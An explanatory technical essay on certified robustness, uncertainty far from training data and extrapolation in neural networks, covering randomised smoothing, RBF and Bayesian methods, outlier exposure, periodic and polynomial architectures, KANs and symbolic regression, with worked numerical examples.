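A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. The guarantee depends on calculating L correctly. Brau and colleagues warn that a common method of estimating spectral norms approaches the true value from below. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 32 layers, the certified radius is 38% too large. In one demonstration, flawed software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius within which attacks still succeeded.

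### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including one with an unknown Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent class. If the two most frequent classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

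To see where the formula comes from, suppose there are only two classes and class A gets 90% of the votes at x. Among all classifiers that give this vote, class A loses its majority after the shortest move when the boundary is flat. That boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64, and the vote is even once x reaches it. With any other classifier that gives the same vote at x, class A keeps its majority for at least that distance. Brau and colleagues show that smoothing is another way to limit a Lipschitz constant, because Φ⁻¹(p_A), as a function of the input, always has a constant of at most 1/σ.

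The guarantee is probabilistic because we can only estimate p_A from a sample. If the network assigns all 100 noisy copies to the same class, p_A is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 0.75 for σ = 0.5 and two classes. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 1.91, so a thousand times as much computation multiplies the radius by only about 2.5.

The more values an image has, the smaller the change to every value that the vote can certify. The vote alone can't rule out a flat boundary at right angles to the direction in which all d values rise together, and changing each value by 0.64/√d is enough to reach such a boundary. It therefore can't certify a change to every value larger than 2.9 brightness steps for CIFAR-10, or 0.4 of a step for an image with 150,000 values.

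More noise would extend the radius, but the noise needed to certify a fixed change to every value grows like √d. To certify a change of four steps to each of 150,000 values with the same vote, σ would have to be about 4.7, nearly five times the difference between black and white. High-resolution images remain recognisable under more noise than small ones, because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of it. But averaging also removes fine detail, so smoothing is least useful where the class depends on that detail.

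### Multimodal models

There is less evidence about models that process both images and text. Bartoldson and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the 2,629 perturbed images that their best network got wrong. It classified 44% of them correctly, compared with about 64% for people. The perturbations targeted a different network, so GPT-4 might do worse against ones computed for it. However, GPT-4 did not classify the unperturbed versions, as people did, so some of its errors may come from the small size of the images rather than the perturbations.

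Models newer than GPT-4 may make fewer of these errors, but better results on one set of images would not establish that a model is robust. Certificates are not yet a practical alternative to such tests. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Randomised smoothing could in principle certify a multimodal model's choice from a fixed list of classes, but running a large model thousands of times for each image would take a lot of compute. Until there is stronger evidence, it is safer to assume that current multimodal models remain sensitive to some small image changes.

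## Can a classifier be made unsure far from its data?

A certified radius covers only inputs near a given image, so a classifier with one can still be certain about an input unlike anything in its training data. For such an input, a cautious classifier would give each of its K classes a probability of about 1/K. Some researchers have tried to achieve this by changing the function the network computes, and others by training it on inputs that belong to no class.

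### Bumps that fade with distance

In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points:

f_k(x) = a_k1 exp(−γ‖x − x_1‖²) + … + a_kn exp(−γ‖x − x_n‖²).

A larger γ makes the bumps narrower. Hein and colleagues prove that such a network becomes unsure at a distance that we can calculate. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. Let A be a bound on the weights, such that for any two classes k and l the sum of |a_ki − a_li| over all training points is at most A. If

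r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)),

then every class has a probability within ε of 1/K.

This follows because no bump is higher than exp(−γr²) at x. The gap between any two logits is therefore at most A exp(−γr²), which the condition limits to ln(1 + Kε). The probability p_k of class k is 1 divided by the sum of exp(f_l − f_k) over all K classes l, and each term of that sum lies between 1/(1 + Kε) and 1 + Kε. So p_k is at most (1 + Kε)/K, which equals 1/K + ε. It is also at least 1/(K(1 + Kε)), which is at least 1/K − ε because (1 − Kε)(1 + Kε) is at most 1.

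With K = 10, γ = 1, A = 50 and ε = 0.01, ln(1.1) is 0.0953, the ratio is 525 and its logarithm is 6.26, so beyond a distance of 2.5 no class gets a probability above 11%. Doubling A raises the distance only to 2.6.

Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how alike two images look. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.1 in every value are 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 apart, so with γ = 1 the network would be unsure about a photograph this far from every training image, however familiar it looks. Wider bumps would cover the photograph, but they would also cover images of other things. A finely textured photograph can be closer to a plain grey image than to a copy of itself shifted by a few pixels.

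RBF networks are also hard to train. Researchers tried them on top of convolutional networks in the 1990s but soon gave them up because the centres were unstable and the gradients vanished (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*). The slope of exp(−r²) has magnitude 0.74 at r = 1 but only about 10^−10 at r = 5, so an example far from every centre produces almost no gradient.

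Gaussian processes become unsure in a similar way. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are related. Suppose the kernel is exp(−r²), where r is the distance between the inputs, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and there is one training example, with target y. At a distance of 2 from that example, the predicted mean is 0.018y and the variance is 0.9997, almost the same as in the prior. But this also relies on a good measure of distance, and van Amersfoort and colleagues say that such kernel methods didn't work on high-dimensional data because they lacked one.

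### Distance between learned features

A network can instead learn the features used to measure distance. SNGP, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process on the features of the last hidden layer. A later paper on SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), argues that uncertainty should depend on the distance to the training data as well as the distance to the decision boundary.

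DUQ, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, gives each class c one centre e_c in feature space and the score

K_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).

Here h(x) is the feature vector, W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of entries in e_c and σ sets the width of the bump. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, and if even that score is low, it marks the input as unfamiliar. Two changes make training stable. Each centre is a moving average of its class's features, and the loss for the correct class is −ln K_c. This loss is proportional to the squared distance, so its slope grows with distance instead of vanishing.

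The weak point of these methods is feature collapse, in which the network maps an unfamiliar input onto familiar features. In an example from van Amersfoort and colleagues, each input has two coordinates, x1 and x2, that both vary by about 1 in the data, and the label depends only on the sign of x1. A network can classify perfectly with the single feature h(x) = x1, but then (1, 1000) has the same feature as (1, 0), and no measure of distance between features can separate them. It isn't obvious that a method should separate them. If x2 is a medical measurement, a value of 1,000 is alarming, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network should ignore it.

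DUQ discourages collapse by penalising the gradient of the summed scores when its length is above or below 1. Penalising only lengths above 1 did not work in the experiments. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation for this speculative, because a function can have a gradient of length 1 and still be insensitive to changes in every direction at right angles to that gradient.

SNGP and the related method DDU, which fits a Gaussian to each class's features, both limit the spectral norms of the layers. In a residual network, each block computes x + g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant a below 1, the block multiplies the distance between two inputs by at least 1 − a and at most 1 + a, so it can't map two different inputs to the same output. But ten blocks with a = 0.5 could shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000, and a layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't preserve every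 distance. *probly* (2026) describes DDU's features as only approximately distance-preserving.

These methods can also be hard to use. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to train properly with a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until the gradient penalty was replaced with spectral normalisation and the setup was carefully tuned. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats a warning that the reliability of such methods depends on the architecture and training choices.

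Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, tested a Gaussian process on the features of an ordinary ResNet-18. On random noise multiplied by 2,000, the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence was 56.5%, compared with 98.7% for the same architecture with a softmax layer. But on photographs from the scene collection LSUN, its average confidence was 77.9%, slightly above the softmax network's 74.5%.

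### Uncertainty about the last layer

Kristiadi and colleagues mainly studied a simpler change, which keeps the trained network and treats only its last-layer weights as uncertain. They replace the single weight vector with a Gaussian distribution whose mean μ is the trained weights. Its covariance Σ comes from the inverse Hessian of the loss, so the weights are most uncertain in the directions where the loss surface is flattest.

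With two classes and features φ, the logit gap then has mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. Averaging the class probability over this distribution gives approximately 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with

z = m / √(1 + πv/8).

Multiplying a distant input by α makes the mean m grow like α and the variance v like α², so the numerator and denominator of z grow at the same rate and z levels off. Suppose the gap is 0.5α, as in the earlier example, and its standard deviation is also 0.5α. At α = 10 the confidence is 82% instead of 99.3%, and it never exceeds about 83%.

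For the general bound, let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. Since |m| is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖ and v is at least λ‖φ‖², the size of z is always below

‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8).

This keeps the confidence below a limit that is less than 1, but the limit may be of little use. With ‖μ‖ = 2, the limit is 96% for λ = 1 but only about 10^−14 below 1 for λ = 0.01. The inequality also holds at every input, including the training points. If the classifier is 99% confident about an input near the data, the limit must be above 99%, so the theorem alone can't guarantee that confidence is lower far from the data than near it.

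In experiments, confidence was often much lower. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the average confidence of the ten-class CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.7% to 17.4%, although the theorem covers only two classes. The MNIST network's confidence stayed at 99.9%, and only a version with uncertainty in all layers lowered it, to 55.6%.

The benefit was small on realistic images. Confidence on LSUN photographs fell from 74.5% to 57.4%, but confidence on CIFAR-10 test images also fell, from 97.1% to 92.8%. The chance that a random test image got a higher confidence than a random LSUN photograph rose only from 91.9% to 92.7%.

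### Infinitely many extra features

To push the far-away confidence all the way down to 1/K, the variance has to grow faster than α². The same three researchers show how in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). They add infinitely many ReLU features with kinks spread evenly outwards from the data, each with a small random weight of mean zero. With one input, a feature with its kink at c contributes (x − c)² to the variance at x, up to a constant, and the sum over all kinks between 0 and x is

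∫ (x − c)² dc = x³/3.

With finitely many features, x eventually passes all the kinks and the variance grows only like x², but with infinitely many, x keeps passing new ones and the variance grows like x³. So z shrinks like α/α^1.5 = 1/√α, and the confidence tends to 50% for two classes. Kristiadi and colleagues use an approximation to the averaged softmax to prove that the confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K.

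The random weights have mean zero, so the extension leaves the average logits unchanged, and we can add it to an already trained network. However, confidence may fall slowly as α grows. If we add 0.01α³ to the variance in the example, the confidence is 79% at α = 10, 67% at 100 and 56% at 1,000.

Kristiadi and colleagues also attached the extra features to the hidden layers and tuned their strength on noise images to detect less distant inputs. They measured the acceptance rate, the share of unfamiliar images that pass a confidence threshold set so that 95% of familiar test images pass. For CIFAR-10, the average rate over five unfamiliar datasets was 38.9% for the ordinary network, 29.8% with an uncertain last layer and 24.2% with the extension. For CIFAR-100, the rates were 72.2%, 69.5% and 63.0%. The theorem does not guarantee these improvements, which depend on the tuning and the learned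 features.

### An extra class that outgrows the others

Rashid and colleagues add a class for unfamiliar inputs and make its logit grow faster than the rest. If G is the vector of last-layer features, an ordinary class has the logit w_c·G + b_c. The extra class has the logit

u·G² + b,

where G² means the square of each feature and every entry of u is positive.

The proof has two cases. If the features grow without limit along a ray, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to ‖G‖, while the extra logit grows at least in proportion to ‖G‖², so the probabilities of all the ordinary classes tend to zero. If the features stay bounded, so do the ordinary logits. Since the extra logit can't fall below b, they can exceed it by only a bounded amount, and no ordinary class can approach a probability of 1. In a ReLU network the features normally grow along almost every ray, so the first case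 applies.

How far away this happens depends on the weights. With a single feature g, an ordinary logit of 5g and an extra logit of 0.1g² − 5, the extra class overtakes the ordinary one only at g ≈ 51. If the training data have g near 1, many unfamiliar images could lie well short of that point, so Rashid and colleagues also train the extra class on 300,000 images from outside the data.

### Training on noise

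A network can also be trained to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs without changing its architecture. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with smoothed noise and penalised the network for being confident about it. In a stronger version, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), they first optimised each noise image to raise the network's confidence, as in their tests of ordinary networks, and then trained the network to be less confident on the optimised images. The table gives the results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

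| | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| Mean confidence on optimised noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Mean confidence on house numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Mean confidence on CIFAR-100 images | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

After training on noise alone, the classifier was still very confident on some inputs close to the noise images. ACET removed most of these cases without raising the test error. It also helped with images of house numbers, but not at all with CIFAR-100 images, which are photographs of objects like those in CIFAR-10.

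An ACET network is still a ReLU network, so its confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray. In the test with scaled noise, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 with ACET. Within the valid range of pixel values, the ACET network was more than 95% confident on only 3.4% of the scaled images, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary network, but for an ACET network trained on house numbers the share was 50.2%.

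### Training on real outlier images

Training on noise does little to prepare a network for unfamiliar photographs, so outlier exposure uses real images from other datasets instead. The network learns to give every class equal probability on these images. In a variant, it learns to assign them to an extra "none" class with an ordinary logit. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces outlier exposure through several fields, where it has different names.

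Rashid and colleagues compared these methods with their own and with DDU. The table gives acceptance rates, so lower is better. The distant inputs are noise multiplied by 10,000, and the last two columns are averages over six unfamiliar datasets, two of which are also noise.

| Method | Distant noise, CIFAR-10 | Six datasets, CIFAR-10 | Six datasets, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
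| DDU | 0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| "None" class, ordinary logit | 20% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Extra class, squared features | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

Success on distant inputs hardly predicts success on the six datasets. DDU rejected all the distant noise and outlier exposure failed on it completely, yet DDU accepted far more of the six datasets than outlier exposure did. The two kinds of extra class did equally well on the six datasets, within the margin of error. Their advantage there must therefore come from the outlier images and the extra class, while the squared features add the guarantee for distant inputs.

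No such guarantee covers realistic images, because the theorems apply only far from the training data, and an unfamiliar photograph may be close to it. A picture of a fox belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes, but it may be as close to the training images as a new picture of a dog. Outlier training can help, provided the outlier images resemble the unfamiliar ones the network is later given. It is unclear how much it helps current models, because these detection rates come from experiments published between 2018 and 2024, which used small images and networks far smaller than those of 2026.

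## Can other building blocks make extrapolation come out right?

A classifier can handle an unfamiliar input by assigning low confidence to its prediction, but a regression model has to follow the right trend beyond the data. ReLU networks continue in straight lines and tanh networks level off, so both fail on most other trends. Researchers have therefore built networks from waves, polynomials and splines, or put known structure into the architecture.

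### Turning the line into a circle

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a tanh network with five hidden layers on sin(x) over one full period, from −π to π, and tested it from π to 3π. They divided the average error by the average size of the target, so predicting zero everywhere would score 100%. The network's error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. When they replaced the input x with sin x and cos x, the error was 0.3% in both ranges.

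The point (sin x, cos x) lies on a circle, and adding 2π to x gives the same point. The training data cover the whole circle, so every test input falls among the training points, and extrapolation in x becomes interpolation on the circle.

This change makes extrapolation worse if the target is not periodic. Suppose the target is y = x. At x = 7.28 the network receives the same inputs as at x = 1, so it predicts about 1. A ReLU network that receives x itself can continue the line correctly.

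Aguilar and colleagues also used a target that looks periodic only within the training range, the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880.

The degree-9 Taylor polynomial of sin(x) around 0 differs from sin(x) by at most 0.007 between −π and π, but at 3π it is about 796, while sin(x) is 0. The table compares each model's predictions beyond the training range with both functions. The polynomial model is SINDy, a method that fits data using a few terms chosen from a list.

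| Model | Trained on | Error against sin(x) | Error against the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with input x | sin(x) | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Network with inputs (sin x, cos x) | sin(x) | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Polynomial model | sin(x) | over 9,999% | 42.5% |
| Polynomial model | the polynomial | over 9,999% | 0.0% |

Periodic inputs can also help with real data. Coding DNA has a pattern that repeats every three letters, because three letters encode one amino acid. Aguilar and colleagues trained a small transformer on yeast DNA to tell coding from non-coding stretches, then tested it on five other organisms. They measured how often the model scored a random coding stretch above a random non-coding one. For a malaria parasite, this was 61% and 48% of the time with two standard ways of encoding position, and 91% with a feature that measures the strength of the three-letter pattern.

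### Learning the frequency

In these experiments the researchers supplied the period. Learning it is much harder for gradient descent. Suppose the model sin(ωx) has to fit data from sin(x) that cover five periods on each side of zero. The average squared error is approximately

1 − sin(u)/u, with u = 10π(ω − 1).

The error is 0 at the right frequency, ω = 1, rises to 1.2 at ω = 1.14 and then oscillates around 1. Gradient descent that starts at ω = 1.2 ends in a local minimum near 1.25, where the error is still about 0.87. More data makes this worse, because with fifty periods on each side the valley around the right frequency is ten times narrower.

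Several designs put the waves into the network itself. In SIREN, every hidden layer computes sin(Wh + b), where h is the previous layer's output. *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (2020) introduces SIREN for storing signals such as sound, and reports a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁵ on one clip. That error measures fit within the range of the data. *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026), a review, stresses that SIREN also depends on its initial weights, which keep the distribution of activations similar from layer to layer.

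A sine network keeps oscillating outside the data, but it doesn't necessarily repeat. For example, sin(x) + sin(√2 x) never repeats. *Understanding Sinusoidal Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a network with one input has period P if every first-layer weight is a whole multiple of 2π/P. Adding P to the input then shifts every first-layer wave by whole cycles, so the output stays the same. Choosing such weights again requires knowing P.

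A rough guess at the frequencies may be enough. In *Hard-constrained neural networks for modelling nonlinear acoustics* (2023), networks with sine activations extrapolated a sound field in time, while ReLU and tanh networks failed to. The researchers had scaled the initial weights by 10 to give the frequencies the right order of magnitude.

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, tried to make training easier by adding a wave to a straight line. Their activation, called Snake, is

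Snake(z) = z + sin²(az)/a.

It never decreases, and the number a sets its frequency. Two opposite units cancel the line and leave a pure wave:

Snake(z) + Snake(−z) = 2 sin²(az)/a = (1 − cos 2az)/a.

With enough such pairs, a network can approximate any reasonably smooth periodic function over the whole line. Ziyin and colleagues call this result a universal extrapolation theorem. Like the universal approximation theorem, it only shows that suitable weights exist. If training leaves the lines with a combined slope of 0.01 instead of zero, the prediction is off by 1 at x = 100.

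In one experiment, Ziyin and colleagues fitted the weekly temperature on a Pacific island. The Snake network continued the seasonal cycle with the right period, while the ReLU and tanh networks could not fit the training data. They also trained networks on a US stock index up to January 2020 and tested them on the next four months. Snake had a mean squared error of 0.0089, compared with 0.0113 for ReLU, but four months is far too short to test a forecast of an economic cycle that lasts eight to ten years. Snake's longer forecast was a global recession from May 2020 until about early 2022, whereas US share prices reached new highs before the end of 2020.

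In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) scaled many periodic signals to lie between −1 and 1, trained networks on five periods either side of zero, and tested them on the next five.

| Method | Mean squared error beyond the data |
|---|---|
| Sine activation | 0.209 |
| Snake, frequency fixed | 0.375 |
| Snake, frequency learned | 0.391 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.071 |
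| Evolutionary search over periods | 0.046 |

For comparison, always predicting 0 for a sine wave of amplitude 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.5. The recurrent network did better by predicting each value from the values just before it. The evolutionary search trained several small networks, each with its own guess of the period, and refined the best guesses, but its first guesses came from a range known to contain the true period.

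Belcak and Wattenhofer also trained a single Snake unit on data from another Snake unit. The trained unit started within 30% of the right frequency, but in most runs it settled in a nearby local minimum. Training tended to raise the frequencies in Snake networks. The wave in Snake has height 1/a, so at high frequencies the activation is almost a straight line.

Two other results provide little evidence on this problem. *FAN* (2024), which combines periodic and ordinary units in each layer, reports strong extrapolation on periodic tasks and some real-world ones, but its suggestion that many other tasks contain hidden periodicity is speculative. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk prove that deep networks with periodic activations can approximate smooth functions at a nearly exponential rate, but their proof doesn't cover inputs outside the range 0 to 1.

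### Polynomial and rational networks

A polynomial network multiplies features together. Chrysos, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Hadamard product in deep learning*, describe a common design, Π-Net, which computes

y_n = (A_n z) ∗ (S_n y_(n−1) + b_n).

Here z is the input, A_n and S_n are weight matrices, b_n is a vector of biases, and ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each step multiplies by another linear function of z, which raises the degree by one. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the degree, while for a general polynomial it grows exponentially.

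A polynomial network can follow a curved trend far beyond the data, as SINDy did when the target was a polynomial. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) uses the neural tangent kernel to analyse how polynomial networks extrapolate, and reports that experiments on known functions agree with the theory.

But small errors in the coefficients grow quickly with distance. Suppose the target is x² and the network learns x² + 0.001x⁴. At x = 3 the error is 0.08, less than 1% of the target. At x = 30 it is 810, or 90% of the target. Stacking layers makes this worse, as it did with the activation z². Ten layers of degree 2 give a polynomial of degree 1,024, and doubling the input multiplies its highest term by about 10^308. Designers often put other activations between the layers to stabilise training.

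Rational networks use ratios of polynomials, which can also level off or fade to zero. Their weakness is the denominator. The functions

x / (1 + 0.001x²) and x / (1 − 0.001x²)

both stay within 1% of x for x between −3 and 3. The first peaks at 15.8 near x = 32 and then fades to zero, while the second grows without limit as x approaches 31.6. A tiny coefficient, which the data may not determine, decides between them. A designer can rule out the second case by keeping the denominator positive, but this doesn't make the first function follow the line.

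### Splines on the connections

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) learns a curve for every connection and adds up the results at each unit. *Free-Knots Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2025) gives the usual form of the curve,

φ(x) = A_b (c_0 B_0(x) + … + c_G B_G(x)) + A_s SiLU(x),

where SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)) is a smooth relative of ReLU. The functions B_j are spline bumps on a fixed grid, and training sets their coefficients c_j and the two weights A_b and A_s.

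The bumps are zero beyond the grid, apart from a short transition at the edges, so only the SiLU term remains. Suppose one connection has learned x² between −1 and 1 with A_s = 1. At x = 3 it returns 2.86, and at x = −3 it returns −0.14, although x² is 9 at both. A KAN whose inputs mostly lie outside the grid essentially behaves like an ordinary SiLU network, as Gaonkar et al. (2026) point out in *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons*. This can also happen inside the network, when one layer's outputs leave the next layer's grid. Widening the grid during training helps with the inputs that occur then, but the data still don't determine the curve beyond those inputs.

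The Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) is named after a theorem that every continuous function of several inputs can be built from sums and continuous functions of one variable. When the one-variable functions are smooth enough, the rate at which a KAN's error falls does not depend on the number of inputs. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, prove that this advantage does not extend to smooth targets in general. To reach an error below a certain threshold on the hardest targets, a KAN needs a number of spline coefficients that grows at least exponentially with the number of inputs.

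They also argue that ordinary networks can approximate suitably structured targets at the same good rates. For four targets from earlier KAN experiments, they converted the KAN solutions exactly into ordinary networks with the activation max(0, x)³, although these networks had more parameters in total. In their tests, ReLU networks memorised random labels for MNIST digits more efficiently than KANs without the SiLU term. These results concern fitting and approximation, so they aren't evidence that KANs extrapolate better or worse than ordinary networks.

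### Fixing the behaviour at infinity

Sometimes we know how the target behaves at extreme inputs, even if it is complicated in between. Antonov, Konikov and Piterbarg use this in finance, as the trade publication Risk.net describes in *Setting boundaries for neural networks*. They first build a spline s(x) that matches the known behaviour of a pricing function for large inputs. A network then learns only the remainder, so that

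prediction = s(x) + r(x),

and a further function inside the network forces r(x) to zero outside a chosen region.

With no interest or dividends, an option to buy a share for 100 is worth almost exactly 900 when the share price is 1,000, and almost nothing when the price is close to zero. A spline can include both limits, so the network cannot spoil the prediction far from its data.

The researchers tested the method on SABR, a standard pricing model whose true values they could calculate. The method works for any function with known limits, but it can't be used to find those limits. In the settlement example, it would give the right long-term prediction only if the engineers already knew that the ground would eventually settle by 100 mm, which is what they want to predict.

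### Finding the formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula made of elementary operations. Equation-learning networks do this with gradient descent. Their units compute sines, products and similar functions, and a penalty removes most of the connections. If the result is the true formula with the right constants, it extrapolates exactly.

Kepler's third law is a favourable case. The time T that a planet takes to orbit its star depends on its distance a from the star and the star's mass M, and in logarithms the law is linear:

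log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M + constant.

Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 planets orbiting their star at less than half the Earth–Sun distance, and tested them on 481 planets further out. Linear regression on the logarithms gave exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, and its error on the distant planets was 3.8%. SINDy's error was 2.1%. A neural network had an error of 79.0% when trained on the raw values and 60.9% when trained on the logarithms. Taking logarithms made the law linear, but the network still did not continue it in a straight line.

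The logarithms helped because they suited the law. Aguilar and colleagues also compared x² with 4^(x−1), which agree at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by at most about 0.25 in between, but at x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. When trained on noisy values of x² for x between 1 and 2, a model that assumed a power law had an error of 3.2% on inputs up to 10, while one that assumed exponential growth had an error above 9,999%.

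How often a search finds the right formula depends on the data and the list of candidates. In 300 trials, Aguilar and colleagues generated data from sin(x) and used cross-validation to choose among sines and cosines, two kinds of polynomial, and the raw input. Cross-validation fits each candidate to part of the training data and tests it on the rest. It selected the sines and cosines in 81.3% of the trials and a polynomial in the rest. We can't treat this as a general success rate, because a realistic search covers far more than four candidates.

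Finding the rule also lets us tell which distant predictions the data support. Rocha and colleagues tested this on a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. Together, the recovered rule and the training data determined the answer to 56.3% of the distant queries. On those queries, ensembles of neural networks were confidently wrong, and distance-based methods rated them as the most uncertain.

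### Building in the minimum

Computing the shortest path through a network of roads requires repeatedly taking a minimum. The Bellman-Ford algorithm does this with the update

d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [ d_(k−1)(v) + w(v, u) ],

where d_k(u) is the shortest distance to place u in at most k steps and w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. If one neighbour offers a route of 3 + 4 = 7 and another a route of 5 + 1 = 6, the answer is 6.

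A graph neural network has almost the same form. At each step, a small ReLU network processes the information from each neighbour, and a fixed operation combines the results. If that operation is the minimum, the ReLU network only has to learn the sum d + w, which is linear. If the operation is a sum, as in most graph networks, the ReLU network has to imitate the minimum itself, and it won't extrapolate that nonlinear function correctly.

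Xu and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. Graph networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated shortest paths to graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths, while those with sums did not. The choice made less difference within the training range. Xu and colleagues also proved that an infinitely wide graph network with a built-in maximum learns to find the largest number of connections at any node exactly, provided that the training graphs are varied enough. The condition fails if, for example, every training graph is a simple ring.

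A change of inputs can have the same effect. To predict how objects move under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network the quantity

m_v (x_v − x_u) / ‖x_v − x_u‖³

for each pair of objects, where m is mass and x is position. The network could have calculated this from its original inputs, so it received no new information. But it now had to learn only a linear function, and it extrapolated better to new masses and distances.

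### Symmetries and conservation laws

If we know that rotating the input doesn't change the answer, we can give the network only the distance r from the centre. Training data from one direction then cover every direction, but the network still has to extrapolate in r. Rocha and colleagues make the general point that the limits of every fitted component also apply to any prediction computed from it.

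Aguilar and colleagues describe a tumour classifier trained on tissue slides from three hospitals. It ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one 99.8% of the time on data from those hospitals, but only 75.4% of the time on slides from another hospital, which used different staining. Converting every slide to a common colour scheme removed this difference, which doesn't matter for the diagnosis, and raised the 75.4% to 98.4%. A random recolouring lowered it to 63.1%.

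Hamiltonian neural networks build in the conservation of energy. The network learns an energy function H(q, p) of position q and momentum p, and the motion follows from

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

The rate of change of H is then (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0, whatever H the network has learned. However, conserving energy does not make the prediction accurate. Suppose the true energy is (q² + p²)/2 and the network learns a value 10% too large everywhere. The predicted motion follows the right circle and conserves the true energy, but it is 10% too fast, so after ten units of time it is one radian ahead.

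### Neural differential equations

A neural differential equation uses a network F to predict how fast a state h changes:

dh/dt = F(h).

A numerical solver then computes the state at later times. The forum essay *The Extrapolation Problem* claims that these models can extrapolate, unlike ordinary networks. One commenter objected that the claim would be more convincing if such models had since achieved the best results on benchmarks.

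The claim is plausible when the state stays within the region the training data cover. A pendulum without friction repeats the same positions and speeds, so we never evaluate F on new inputs, however far ahead we predict. Small errors still add up, and a model that runs 1% too fast is half a period ahead after fifty periods.

If the state leaves that region, the model has to extrapolate in the state instead of in time. In the settlement example, the true equation is dS/dt = 0.5(100 − S). The first two years of data cover settlements S up to 63 mm, but by year 10 the settlement is 99 mm. If F continues in the same straight line beyond 63 mm, the prediction for year 10 is correct. If F levels off there, at 18.4 mm a year, the prediction is 63 + 8 × 18.4 ≈ 210 mm. Continuing in a straight line works here because the true rate is linear in S, but it made the ReLU network that predicted settlement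 directly from time fail.

### One assumption in place of another

Each of these designs replaces one assumption about the unseen region with another, so it extrapolates well only if the new assumption matches the target. Rocha and colleagues argue that built-in symmetries, conservation laws and external memory work only where a person has supplied the right structure.

Pretraining can also supply an assumption. In Aguilar and colleagues' experiment, TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, continued the sine wave with an error of 8.9% without any periodic inputs. But it also predicted waves when the data came from the polynomial, and its error there was 99.8%.

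A partly correct assumption can make extrapolation worse than no assumption at all. On a target with four periodic inputs that affect one another, Aguilar and colleagues converted only some of the inputs to sines and cosines. The error outside the training range was between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 without any conversion. In another test, they converted every input but set the frequency 10% too low, and the error outside the range rose from 0.008 to 0.258. The error inside the range was slightly lower than with the right frequency, so a good fit to the training data would not have revealed the mistake.

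A few measurements just beyond the training range are more informative than cross-validation. When Aguilar and colleagues used them to choose between the four candidates for sin(x), they picked the right one in all 300 trials. This worked because the polynomials depart from the sine wave soon after the training range ends. Candidates that also agree where the extra measurements were taken could still diverge further out.
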